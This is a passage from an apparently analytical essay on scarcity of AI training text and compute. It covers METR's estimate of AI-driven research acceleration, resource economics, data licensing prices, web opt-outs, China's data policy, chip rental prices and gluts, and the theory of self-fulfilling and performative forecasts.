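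On Anthropic's version of the ECI, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this acceleration. METR attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI, but called that share very uncertain. People still directed the research, and AI mostly assisted them.

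If training compute didn't speed up, algorithms and data must account for the change. Assuming compute grew fivefold a year and algorithms improved threefold a year before October 2025, effective compute grew 15-fold a year. Growing 1.9 times as fast would raise that to roughly 170-fold. Compute would still contribute a factor of 5, so algorithms and data would have to contribute a factor of about 34, or about 12 at the bottom of the interval. These rates are industry averages and may not fit Anthropic, but even 12 is far above the usual estimate of three.

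This is evidence against the model in Whitfill and colleagues, in which progress can't accelerate unless compute does. It isn't decisive, because their model includes compute for experiments and METR's confident statement was about training. It also doesn't settle the value of *σ*. Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year, so its AI researchers weren't working with a fixed supply. A better test would be to study a laboratory that added AI researchers while its compute stayed the same.

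In informal polls, staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if individual gains were that large, the company's overall gain could be much smaller. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and the rest, such as waiting for experiments, took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about twice as fast.

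METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. It had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation and was not confident in this assessment. The index covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster by comparison.

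Outsiders can't examine the strongest evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. In November, METR had the data to investigate this, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He also agreed with many of METR's conclusions, though he thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

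Some readers drew stronger conclusions. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away. The extrapolation assumes that the bottlenecks stay absent, the part of the assessment METR trusts least. But the forecasters who expected little acceleration were wrong. Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

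Automated research also creates rebound inside the laboratories. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month. At that pace it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so the growth has to slow soon. Until then, the agents that search for ways to save compute use chips that are also needed for experiments, training runs and paying customers.

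## How prices, owners and governments respond to scarcity

When experiments, training runs and paying customers all need the same chips, price usually determines who gets them. The run-out formulas omit prices, even though buyers and sellers often see a shortage coming and act before it arrives.

Suppose the price of copper doubles. Builders switch to plastic pipes, while motor manufacturers, who have no good substitute, pay more. Mining companies open new mines and extract ore that they already knew about but could not mine profitably at the old price. Geologists call all the copper in the ground the resource. Reserves are the part that companies can extract profitably at today's price with today's methods. A higher price therefore increases reserves even if nobody finds new copper.

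### Hotelling's rule

Harold Hotelling (1931), in *The Economics of Exhaustible Resources*, worked out how the price should rise as a resource runs out. A mine owner can sell a ton of ore now and invest the profit, or leave the ore in the ground and sell it later. Owners are willing to do either only if the profit per ton grows at the rate of interest. If *p* is the price, *c* the cost of extraction and *r* the yearly interest rate, then after *t* years

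$$p_t - c = (p_0 - c)(1 + r)^t$$

If ore sells for $30 a ton and costs $10 to extract, and the interest rate is 5%, the $20 profit doubles to $40 in about 14 years and the price reaches $50. If owners learn that there is less ore than they thought, they hold some back and the price rises immediately, long before the ore runs out.

The rule assumes that owners compete and know the size of the stock and future demand. It also assumes that extraction costs stay constant and nobody finds more ore. These assumptions rarely hold. In a 2009 review of the evidence, John Livernois concluded that new technology and changing beliefs about the size of the resource usually influenced prices more.

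AI inputs don't fit the rule either, since training doesn't use up text and nobody can store computing power. Expectations still affect prices, because a developer who expects a chip shortage in 2028 has a reason to sign a contract in 2026.

### Oil and metals

M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, forecast in 1956 when American oil production would peak. He drew a bell-shaped curve by hand, with the area under it equal to all the oil he thought companies would ever recover. The peak would come around 1965 if that total was 150 billion barrels and around 1970 if it was 200 billion, so a third more oil delayed it by only five years. Production did peak in 1970, at 9.6 million barrels a day, about 17% above his curve.

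High prices did not reverse the decline in American oil production for decades. Oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, then more than doubled at the end of the decade. By 1981 American companies were using over three times as many drilling rigs as in 1973, but the states outside Alaska and Hawaii were producing less oil than they had then. National output fell to 5 million barrels a day in 2008.

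Then companies began to combine horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks rock with high-pressure fluid, to extract oil from shale formations. Geologists had long known about this oil but had not counted it as reserves. Prices near $100 a barrel helped pay for the wells. Production passed its 1970 level in 2018 and reached about 13 million barrels a day in 2023. Hubbert's forecast held for nearly forty years and then failed because companies learned to recover oil he had left out. The technique took time to develop, and Mitchell Energy had spent most of the 1980s and 1990s learning to get gas out of a single shale formation in Texas.

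A bet tested the same mechanism on metals. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich and two of his colleagues that resources would not become scarcer. Ehrlich's side chose $200 worth each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the inflation-adjusted price of the five had risen by 1990, Simon would pay the difference, and if it had fallen, Ehrlich would. World population grew by about 800 million, but the price fell by more than half, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

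Simon was right about the decade, but he was also lucky with the timing. *Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) found that Ehrlich would have won in most ten-year periods since 1900. The bet began after a commodity boom, and a cartel that had supported the price of tin collapsed in 1985. A ten-year price change can reflect events like these more than depletion, so the bet is weak evidence for either man's view of the long run.

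### What developers pay for text

Developers copied most of their training text from the open web for free, but they now also pay for some text. Few sellers publish their terms, so most price figures come from press reports.

| Buyer and seller | Reported terms |
|---|---|
| OpenAI and News Corp (2024) | Over $250 million for five years, partly in credits for OpenAI products |
| Google and Reddit (2024) | About $60 million a year |
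| Microsoft and HarperCollins (2024) | $5,000 per book for three years, shared with the author |
| Amazon and *The New York Times* (2025) | $20 million to $25 million a year |

Some of these deals also let the buyer show the text in its products, so the sums overstate what developers pay for training alone.

In April 2024 the head of the data seller Defined.ai told Reuters that ordinary text sold for about a tenth of a cent per word. At that price, the 100 trillion usable tokens on the indexed web would cost $80 billion. HarperCollins charged about sixty times as much, 6 cents a word, for an 80,000-word book.

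Text written to order costs far more. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to write and grade training material, said in 2025 that it paid them $85 an hour on average. At that rate, an expert who writes 1,000 words in an eight-hour day costs 68 cents a word. An earlier section imagined ten thousand experts producing about 3 billion tokens a year, which would cost $1.7 billion. Anthropic spends more than that on compute in three weeks, so a large laboratory could afford it.

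Prices for existing text also depend on whether developers need permission to use it. In June 2025 the American judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could legally train on books it had bought and scanned, but could not legally keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion over the pirated copies, about $3,000 per book. If other courts also allow training on purchased books, a developer who can scan a second-hand copy has little reason to pay $5,000 for a licence. Owners of online text would then have to rely on controlling access to it.

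### When owners close access

Website owners can list unwanted crawlers in a file called robots.txt and forbid crawling in their terms of service. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) measured how common both restrictions had become on 14,000 web domains that supply three widely used training datasets. They examined the domains that contributed the most text and a random sample of 10,000, using archived copies of the sites to track the rules from 2016 to April 2024.

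Most of the change came in the final year, after ChatGPT had become popular. By the end of that year, robots.txt files fully restricted at least 5% of the tokens in C4, one of the three datasets, and at least 28% of those from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4. Sites' robots.txt files and terms of service often contradicted each other, partly because robots.txt cannot permit a search engine's use of a page while forbidding training on it.

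If these percentages applied to all usable text, and demand grew 2.4-fold a year, losing 5% would make the text run out about three weeks sooner, losing 28% four and a half months sooner, and losing 45% eight months sooner. The immediate effect is probably smaller, because blocking a crawler does not delete the copies developers already have. The loss grows as those copies become outdated.

Later measurements suggest that the better sites are closing to AI crawlers fastest. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that the share of reputable news sites blocking at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025. Only 9% of misinformation sites blocked any. The average quality of the open web may therefore fall even if its size hardly changes.

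Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested what developers lose by respecting these restrictions. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with and without data from sites that had opted out by January 2025. Leaving out those sites hardly reduced the models' general knowledge, but excluding major publishers made them worse at biomedical topics. This is consistent with prices, which are highest for specialised text that is hard to replace.

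Crawlers can ignore robots.txt. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge crawlers, reported that AI bots did so in about 13% of their requests in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3% two quarters earlier. TollBit benefits from publishers' concern about crawling, and many of those bots were fetching pages to answer users' questions rather than to train models. Owners who want to enforce a restriction need software that blocks the crawler. In July 2025 Cloudflare, whose network serves about a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and tested a system that lets owners charge crawlers for each page. Blocking crawlers can therefore be a first step towards selling access, though mostly large developers will be able to afford it.

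### China's plan for national datasets

Chinese developers face a shortage of Chinese text on top of the general shortage. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that Chinese makes up 1.3% of global web content, a figure from W3Techs, which counts websites. English makes up nearly half. Table.Media's *AI* (2024) puts Chinese at 5.2% of Common Crawl and English at 43.2%. Even the higher share implies only about 7 trillion tokens of Chinese text in Common Crawl, of which perhaps 1.4 trillion are usable.

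Chinese models could keep improving despite these figures. Most of Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens must have been in languages other than Chinese or written by models. Developers can also translate English text, but a translated American textbook won't teach a model Chinese law or how a hospital in Chengdu keeps its records. A lot of Chinese writing is on platforms such as WeChat and Douyin, which, as Stan notes, do not share their data with outside developers.

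The Chinese government has made the supply of data a matter of national policy. In April 2026 the National Data Administration's *Implementation Plan* (2026), then a draft, set the goal of building datasets for important industries by the end of 2028, but gave no target for their size. The draft encouraged government departments and state-owned companies to budget for data purchases, and proposed pricing datasets by the token. It also proposed using synthetic data where real data are scarce and widening the fair use of copyrighted work. Wider fair use could undermine the effort to encourage data purchases, because it leaves developers with less reason to pay.

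The administration issued the final plan in June. Hoffman's *Databases Centralized for AI Development* (2026) says the plan covers 19 sectors and five areas of innovation, and describes a national platform where suppliers list datasets and users search for them. Trivium China's *NDA's sectoral AI datasets plan gets less ambitious* (2026) suggests that officials were struggling with intellectual property. Hoffman also argues that the plan serves political control. The official standard for a high-quality dataset requires a "correct" viewpoint, and the plan covers data for public security and the social credit system.

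By official counts, China had more than 35,000 high-quality datasets in June 2025, totalling over 400 petabytes, and about 120,000 a year later, totalling over 1,565 petabytes, according to Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026). At four bytes per token, that much text would be more than a hundred times the estimated text on the whole web, so most of the data must be images, video, sensor readings and other records. Such data may be useful for factories and robots, but they do little to relieve a shortage of Chinese text.

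In October 2026 China also created a state-owned company, National Data Group. The News International's *China establishes state-owned national data group to fuel AI and digital economy* says the company will combine data from different regions and industries and sell access to it. Its projects and terms of access were still undisclosed, according to *Китай создал государственную компанию для развития ИИ и управления национальными данными* (2026). The state can order its own agencies to share data they would not have sold at any price, but it has not shown that it can get private platforms to share valuable data with their competitors.

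### How many tokens the world's chips can produce

Scarce compute was easier to observe in 2026 because customers noticed it directly. In May, Epoch AI estimated how many output tokens the newest Nvidia chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large open model from Moonshot AI.

To answer a request, a chip first reads the input, which mainly requires arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token at a time, and for each token it has to fetch the model's parameters from memory. Operators handle many users' requests in one batch so that they share each fetch. For requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, a rack of 72 chips serving *B* users takes roughly

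$$\max(1.5B,\ 869 + 0.5B)\ \text{milliseconds}$$

The first term is the time for arithmetic and the second is the time for moving data. Because the chips can do both at once, the longer time determines the speed. Output rises with the number of users up to about 869. Beyond that, arithmetic limits output, and more users only make everyone wait longer.

This calculation was too optimistic, so Epoch AI adjusted it to match 111 real tests. The adjustment lowered the estimated output of a rack from about 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. Nvidia had sold about 48,000 such racks by the end of 2025. Together they could produce about 20 billion tokens a second for these short requests, but only 500 million for requests with 128,000 input tokens, which are more typical of long coding sessions.

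To estimate demand, Epoch AI started with software engineers, the heaviest users, and assumed that 47% of the world's 30 million used AI every day. If they all used as much as employees of Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. Total token use had been growing about tenfold a year, while capacity was growing 3.4-fold. The ratio of capacity to use therefore falls by a factor of about 2.9 (10/3.4) each year, and the formula for a reusable stock gives the time until demand catches up.

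| Input tokens per request | Capacity (tokens a second) | Time left at low demand | Time left at high demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 4.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 3.2 years | 5 months |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 10 months | None |

The range is too wide for the estimate to show when a general shortage would begin, but it does suggest that compute for long coding tasks would run short first. The chips in the estimate provided only about 40% of the world's AI computing power, so total capacity was higher. But Lennart Heim, a compute researcher interviewed by Scientific American, cites reports that AI companies use about 60% of their compute for research and development rather than for customers. More efficient models would also change both sides of the comparison.

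### Usage limits, cancelled products and higher rents

In late March 2026, some of Anthropic's heaviest users reached their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Anthropic told subscribers they would reach their limits faster at peak times, and it stopped some third-party tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began shutting down Sora, its video generator. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026) quotes an analyst who says OpenAI wanted the compute for its core services. In China that September, a leading AI app made free users who reached their limit wait a week, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 highest price in the Yangtze River Delta rises again*.

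Closing Sora fits the textbook mechanism because OpenAI moved compute to work it considered more valuable. The usage limits are a different response. A subscriber who uses ten times as much AI costs the company about ten times as much but pays the same monthly fee. Heim thinks the companies preferred limits to higher prices so that everyone could keep using the product. Limits hold down total use, but they can also block extra use that a customer would have paid for.

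Companies that rent out chips raised their prices. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) reports Silicon Data figures showing that the hourly rent for an H100 rose from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 in August. Rent for the B200, a newer chip, rose from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80. Ornn, another price tracker, shows a much larger increase for the B200. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz used Ornn's data to report in October that rents had risen since January by 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

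The later date may explain part of the disagreement. Most capacity is also sold under private contracts, so each tracker covers only part of the market. The rise in H100 rents is still strong evidence of scarcity, because chips normally lose value as better ones come out.

Higher rents encouraged new supply. In November, The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reported that some start-ups that had only rented chips had begun to buy them because they found it hard to get enough capacity. But buying was getting more expensive too. One Nvidia workstation chip that cost about $8,565 in March 2025 now had a list price of $16,000, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*. The research firm TrendForce expected memory to remain in short supply through 2027.

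### Why a glut can follow a shortage

Suppose customers want 150 units of compute at the normal price but suppliers have only 100. New capacity takes two years to build. Each year, builders order enough to fill the current shortage, without counting what others have already ordered.

| Year | Demand | Capacity | New orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| 3 | 150 | 150 | 0 |
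| 4 | 150 | 200 | 0 |

The price is still high in year 2 because none of the new capacity has arrived, so builders order enough to fill the same gap again. By year 4, a quarter of the capacity is idle. If construction took one year, the first orders would arrive before builders placed the second, and there would be no glut.

Growing demand can absorb the surplus. If demand started growing by 50% a year in year 4, it would reach 200 units in about eight months. But growth is also hard to predict. Builders who expect demand to double each year and need two years to build will quadruple capacity. If demand grows by only 50% a year, demand will be 2.25 times its old level when they finish, and 44% of the capacity will be idle. If building took one year, the same mistake would leave 25% idle.

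Suppliers who fear this may build too little. Heim says TSMC would go bankrupt if it built a factory and couldn't keep it about 80% busy, so TSMC hesitates when an AI company asks for vastly more chips. This caution makes a glut less likely but prolongs the shortage.

The Star's *Tech war* (2024) described a glut of AI data centres in China. Officials had tacitly told many government-backed projects to prefer Chinese chips, which are harder to combine into large clusters. China's daily token use then grew from just over 1 trillion at the start of 2025 to 140 trillion in March 2026, according to the head of the National Data Administration, quoted by the Fujian provincial government (2026). By September 2026, rents for H100 servers in the Yangtze River Delta were rising.

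Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, expected the global shortage of 2026 to be temporary too, because suppliers were preparing to spend a trillion dollars or more on data centres. He compares AI with mobile data. Smartphones overwhelmed phone networks when they became popular. Operators then expanded the networks and traffic grew enormously, but the operators' share prices stayed flat. He thinks this comparison is better than one with the fibre-optic cables of the 1990s, which companies laid far ahead of demand, though he doesn't think any analogy can predict the outcome.

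Signs of a surplus appeared within months. On 30 November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a "sudden overhang of supply". NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* gives some of the figures. One executive said multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30% to 40% in a few weeks, and another had signed leases up to 20% below October's average. At an event for trading chip contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% to buy. Ornn's hourly price for a B200 fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November.

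If that price had held steady since October, it was still about twice January's level after the fall. The larger drop in multi-year rents matters more for forecasting, because those contracts reflect what buyers expect chips to be worth later, but the evidence for it comes from only a few people's accounts. World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* relays a TechCrunch report that price indexes had stayed fairly stable, which could mean that some companies had rented too much while others still needed more. The same report says that total spending on AI had stalled, partly because use had not grown enough to make up for lower token prices. If spending stays flat, builders have overestimated demand. One month of falling rents is too short a period to show whether they have, just as a decade of metal prices was too short to settle the argument between Simon and Ehrlich.

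### When higher prices do not help

Some limits stay fixed however much anyone spends. Nobody can buy more text written before chatbots existed, the only large supply that developers can be sure people wrote without a chatbot's help. Nor can anyone pay to make signals between chips travel faster than light.

Other responses come too late. Heim points out that gas turbine manufacturers, whose industry had been flat for a decade, can't suddenly multiply their output to meet data centres' demand for power. If text runs out in two years but a substitute takes five years to develop, demand growing at its previous rate would be 14 times the stock by the time the substitute arrived. Developers would have to slow down in the meantime, however much they were willing to pay.

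Prices also fail when those using a resource don't pay its full cost. A developer who copies a public website pays nothing to the people who wrote it and often nothing towards running it. Donors to the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, pay for the traffic when developers copy its sites. The foundation reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth used for downloading its images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of automated programs collecting data for AI.

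Free copying also means that a shortage of text doesn't reward people for writing more. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, with similar sites in Russia and China, where fewer people could use ChatGPT. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow fell about 25% relative to the other sites. The missing posts hardly affect the date when AI runs out of text, but old archives can't answer programmers' questions about new software.

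## Forecasts that change what they predict

Companies can respond to scarcity itself or to a forecast of it. A company that can't get enough chips will pay more for them whether or not anyone has forecast a shortage. If it reads that public text will run out in 2028 and hires a team to make synthetic data while text is still plentiful, it is responding to the forecast. Forecasters can treat responses to scarcity as one more trend, but responses to a forecast depend on the date they announce.

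Outsiders can rarely tell whether the company hired that team because its managers read the forecast or because its own engineers had counted the text they had left. To find out, they would need to know what the company would have done if the forecast had never appeared.

### Bank runs, epidemics and traffic jams

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it come true. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) imagined a sound bank in 1932 whose depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money. The bank fails because it can't pay everyone at once. By contrast, astronomers who predict the return of Halley's comet don't affect its orbit.

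Merton added that the people who spread the rumour would cite the bank's failure as proof that they had been right. If many people act on a forecast and it comes true, that is therefore only weak evidence that the forecaster understood the situation.

Merton called the opposite case a suicidal prophecy, and the usual term now is a self-defeating forecast. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of an epidemic forecast that prompts drastic public health measures. If the measures work, the forecast looks wrong, even if it was right about what would have happened without them.

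Merton's main subject was racial prejudice, and there he had evidence as well as a parable. White trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions because they saw them as strikebreakers. Thousands of the excluded workers, who were unemployed, then did take strikers' jobs. Merton pointed out that Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in industries where the unions later admitted Black workers. A similar comparison would settle many arguments about AI forecasts, but a published run-out date reaches the whole industry at once, so there is no unexposed group to compare against.

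Whether a forecast fulfils or defeats itself depends partly on how people react to one another. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) distinguishes people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do from people who do the same. Drivers avoid a road they expect to be crowded, so a forecast of a traffic jam tends to prevent it. Depositors withdraw their money when they expect others to, so a forecast of a bank run tends to start one. Both reactions occur in markets for AI inputs. Data-centre builders hold back if they expect competitors to build too much, so a forecast of a glut makes one less likely. Chip buyers order early if they expect others to, so a forecast of a shortage can bring it on.

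### Whether a published forecast can still come true

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts that two papers answered him in 1954. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) studied prices, and a paper by Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which can attract votes to the leading candidate or to the underdog. Both papers proved that at least one forecast would still come true after being announced, if the outcome responds continuously to the announcement and stays within a bounded range.

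The proof is short when the forecast is a single number. Suppose the outcome is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *R*(*x*) be the outcome that follows if forecasters announce *x*. Because the outcome can't be below 0 or above 1, the difference *R*(*x*) − *x* is zero or more when *x* is 0, and zero or less when *x* is 1. If *R* has no jumps, the difference must be zero for some *x* from 0 to 1, and announcing that *x* produces an outcome equal to the forecast. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point.

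Suppose that text will run out in 2028 if nobody reacts to a forecast. Developers ignore any date from 2036 on because it is too far away. For each year before 2036 that forecasters announce, developers find enough substitutes to postpone the run-out by half a year. If *a* is the announced year, text actually runs out in

$$R(a) = 2028 + 0.5 \times (2036 - a)$$

Forecasters who ignore developers' response announce 2028, and text runs out in 2032. If they learn this and announce 2032, developers relax and text runs out in 2030. Announcing 2030 gives 2031, and announcing 2031 gives 2030.5. Further revisions settle near 2030.7, the only date that comes true after forecasters announce it. Forecasters who knew the formula could find that date directly by solving *R*(*a*) = *a*.

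Repeated revisions settle on one date only if developers respond weakly enough to the forecast. Suppose they postpone the run-out by *k* years for each year that the forecast date falls before 2036. Each revision then multiplies the forecast's distance from the fixed point (the date that would prove correct if announced) by *k* and moves the forecast to the other side of that point. The distance shrinks only if *k* is less than 1. The table starts each series at 2031.

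| | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First announcement | 2031 | 2031 | 2031 |
| Second | 2030.5 | 2033 | 2035.5 |
| Third | 2030.8 | 2031 | 2028.8 |
| Fourth | 2030.6 | 2033 | 2038.9 |
| Date that would come true | 2030.7 | 2032 | 2032.8 |

With a response of one for one, the forecasters alternate between two wrong dates forever. With a stronger response, they start less than two years from the right date and get further away with each revision. The formula stops making sense for forecast dates after 2036, since ignoring a forecast can't bring the run-out forward. If developers don't react to those later dates, the last column ends up alternating between 2028 and 2040. A correct announcement exists in all three columns, but forecasters who just correct their last error reach it only in the first.

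The example assumes that developers undo their response whenever forecasters announce a later date. In practice, a laboratory that has learned to make good synthetic data keeps that ability. If the response to the first announcement were permanent, announcing a run-out in 2028 would delay it to 2032, and the forecasters' first revision would be correct.

### Jumps, several right answers and unknown reactions

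The theorem fails if the response to a forecast jumps. Suppose a government will pay for a large new text archive if official forecasters announce that text will run out before 2031, and will do nothing otherwise. Text would run out in 2033 with the archive and in 2029 without it. No announcement can come true, because any date before 2031 leads the government to pay for the archive, which delays the shortage until 2033, while any later date leaves it at 2029.

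Such thresholds are common in politics, where a parliament either passes a law or doesn't. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites the sociologist Richard Henshel's view that continuous responses are so unrealistic in social settings that the theorem rarely applies. This seems too strong for run-out dates, because hundreds of companies make separate decisions about data and chips, and many small jumps at different dates add up to a nearly smooth response. The objection is stronger where a single government or chip manufacturer decides.

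Sometimes any of several different forecasts would come true if announced. Suppose chip buyers need 100 units and factories can make 110. If forecasters announce that there will be enough, buyers order 100 and there is enough. If forecasters announce a shortage, each buyer orders a fifth more as a reserve, total orders reach 120, and there is a shortage. Merton's bank was in the same position, since depositors would have been right to trust it as long as others did. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a similar case in which an AI system predicts that a share price will fall, people sell because of the prediction, and the price falls. The system's users might have preferred a different forecast that would also have come true.

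Forecasters may have no way to find the right announcement even when exactly one exists. Palacio-Vera points out that they would need to know people's whole response, including how far people believe them. In the run-out example, suppose that forecasters announce 2030.7 but only half of the developers take notice, so that *k* is 0.25 instead of 0.5. Text then runs out in 2029.3, more than a year earlier than announced. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of trade under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not even exist unless forecasters use only a very narrow class of data. This is true even in an otherwise well-behaved economy.

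Palacio-Vera's own model is more encouraging. In it, forecasters can make a correct prediction without knowing how many people believe them, if enough people do the opposite of what they expect others to do and adjust their expectations after each mistake. But people can learn from their mistakes only if the situation repeats, as morning traffic jams do, and public text will be used up only once.

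The theorem contradicts Morgenstern's claim that correct public forecasts are impossible in principle. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties in predicting social events would exist even if nobody published the forecast. This seems right so far for forecasts of when text will run out. The 80% interval of the 2024 forecast covers six years, mostly because the stock of text and the growth in its use are uncertain, while the response in the worked example moves the date by less than three years.

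### Predictions that are stable and predictions that are best

The same problem arises in machine learning, because people often act on a model's predictions. If a bank's model gives a loan applicant a high risk of default, the bank may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank then retrains the model on the new defaults, and the cycle continues. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues asked under what conditions this cycle settles and how good the resulting model is.

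They describe a model by its parameters *θ*, and write *D*(*θ*) for the distribution of data that results when people act on its predictions. The loss *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*) is the model's error on a case *z*. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produced would not change it:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\ \ell(z;\theta)$$

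A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error on the data that it would itself produce:

$$\theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\ \ell(z;\theta)$$

To check whether a model is stable, we take the data that resulted from using it and see whether another model fits them better. Finding the optimal model also requires us to work out how using each alternative would have changed the data.

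The biased-coin example in Perdomo and colleagues also applies to a chip shortage. Suppose the chance of a shortage is 70% if forecasters announce 50%, and rises by 0.2 percentage points for every point they add. If they announce 75%, the chance is 75%, so that forecast is stable. Its expected squared error, counting a shortage as 1 and no shortage as 0, is 0.1875. If they announce 83%, the chance is only 77%, but the expected squared error falls slightly, to 0.1833. Exaggerating improves their score because it makes a shortage more likely and therefore easier to predict.

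Perdomo and colleagues also proved when repeated retraining settles on a single stable model. For loss functions that are smooth and curve upwards everywhere, it always does if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here *ε* is the most that the data can shift when the parameters move by one unit. *γ* measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and *β* measures how much the slope of the loss can change when the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*, so retraining settles if people react weakly enough to each change in the model. It can fail to settle if *ε* reaches *γ*/*β*, or if the loss has no positive *γ* or no finite *β*.

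This generalizes the rule from the worked example. If the loss is the squared error of an announced date, *γ* and *β* are both 2, so *ε* must be below 1. In the first column of the table, *ε* is 0.5, and each revision halves the distance. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that stable and optimal models are close together when the response is weak. The distance between them is at most 2*Lε*/*γ*, where *L* is the most the loss can change when an outcome changes by one unit.

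When the outcome responds strongly to the forecast, a stable forecast can be the worst one available. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which *ε* is between half the limit and the limit, and retraining converges to the model with the highest error. For the chip shortage, suppose the chance is 10% plus 0.8 times whatever forecasters announce. If they first announce 90%, the chance is 82%. If they then announce 82%, it is about 76%, and further revisions bring them toward 50%. A forecast of 50% is stable and exactly right, but it doesn't indicate whether a shortage is more likely than not, and its expected squared error is 0.25. Announcing 100% or 0% would misstate the chance by ten percentage points but reduce the expected squared error to 0.10.

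Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two ways of predicting well "learning" and "steering". A forecaster learns by fitting predictions to the world as it is, and steers by pushing the world towards an outcome that is easier to predict. In the last example, the forecasters score equally well whether they cause a shortage or prevent one, though buyers would care a great deal which happened.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, later proved that forecasters can efficiently find predictions that are right on average even if the response is discontinuous, provided that outcomes stay within a bounded range. The method lets forecasters choose announcements at random. In the government archive example, they could toss a coin to decide whether to announce 2031 or a day earlier. Text would run out in 2029 half the time and in 2033 half the time, so the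 forecasts would be right on average, but each would miss by two years. Perdomo makes the same criticism of his own result, showing that predictions can pass demanding tests of calibration and yet explain none of the variation in outcomes.

Most of this theory applies only loosely to run-out dates, because a run-out forecast is a single announcement about a single event. A bank, by contrast, makes thousands of predictions about individual borrowers, sees how they turn out, and retrains. The method in Perdomo also needs many observed outcomes, and its error shrinks with the square root of their number. Run-out forecasters can observe parts of the response, such as new data purchases or chip orders, but they see the outcome too late to revise the forecast.

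### Moore's law as a target

The best-documented case of a forecast that changed an industry comes from computer chips. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, plotted five data points and forecast that the number of components on the cheapest kind of chip would double every year for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 in 1975. Mollick (2006) judges this forecast quite accurate in *Establishing Moore's Law*.

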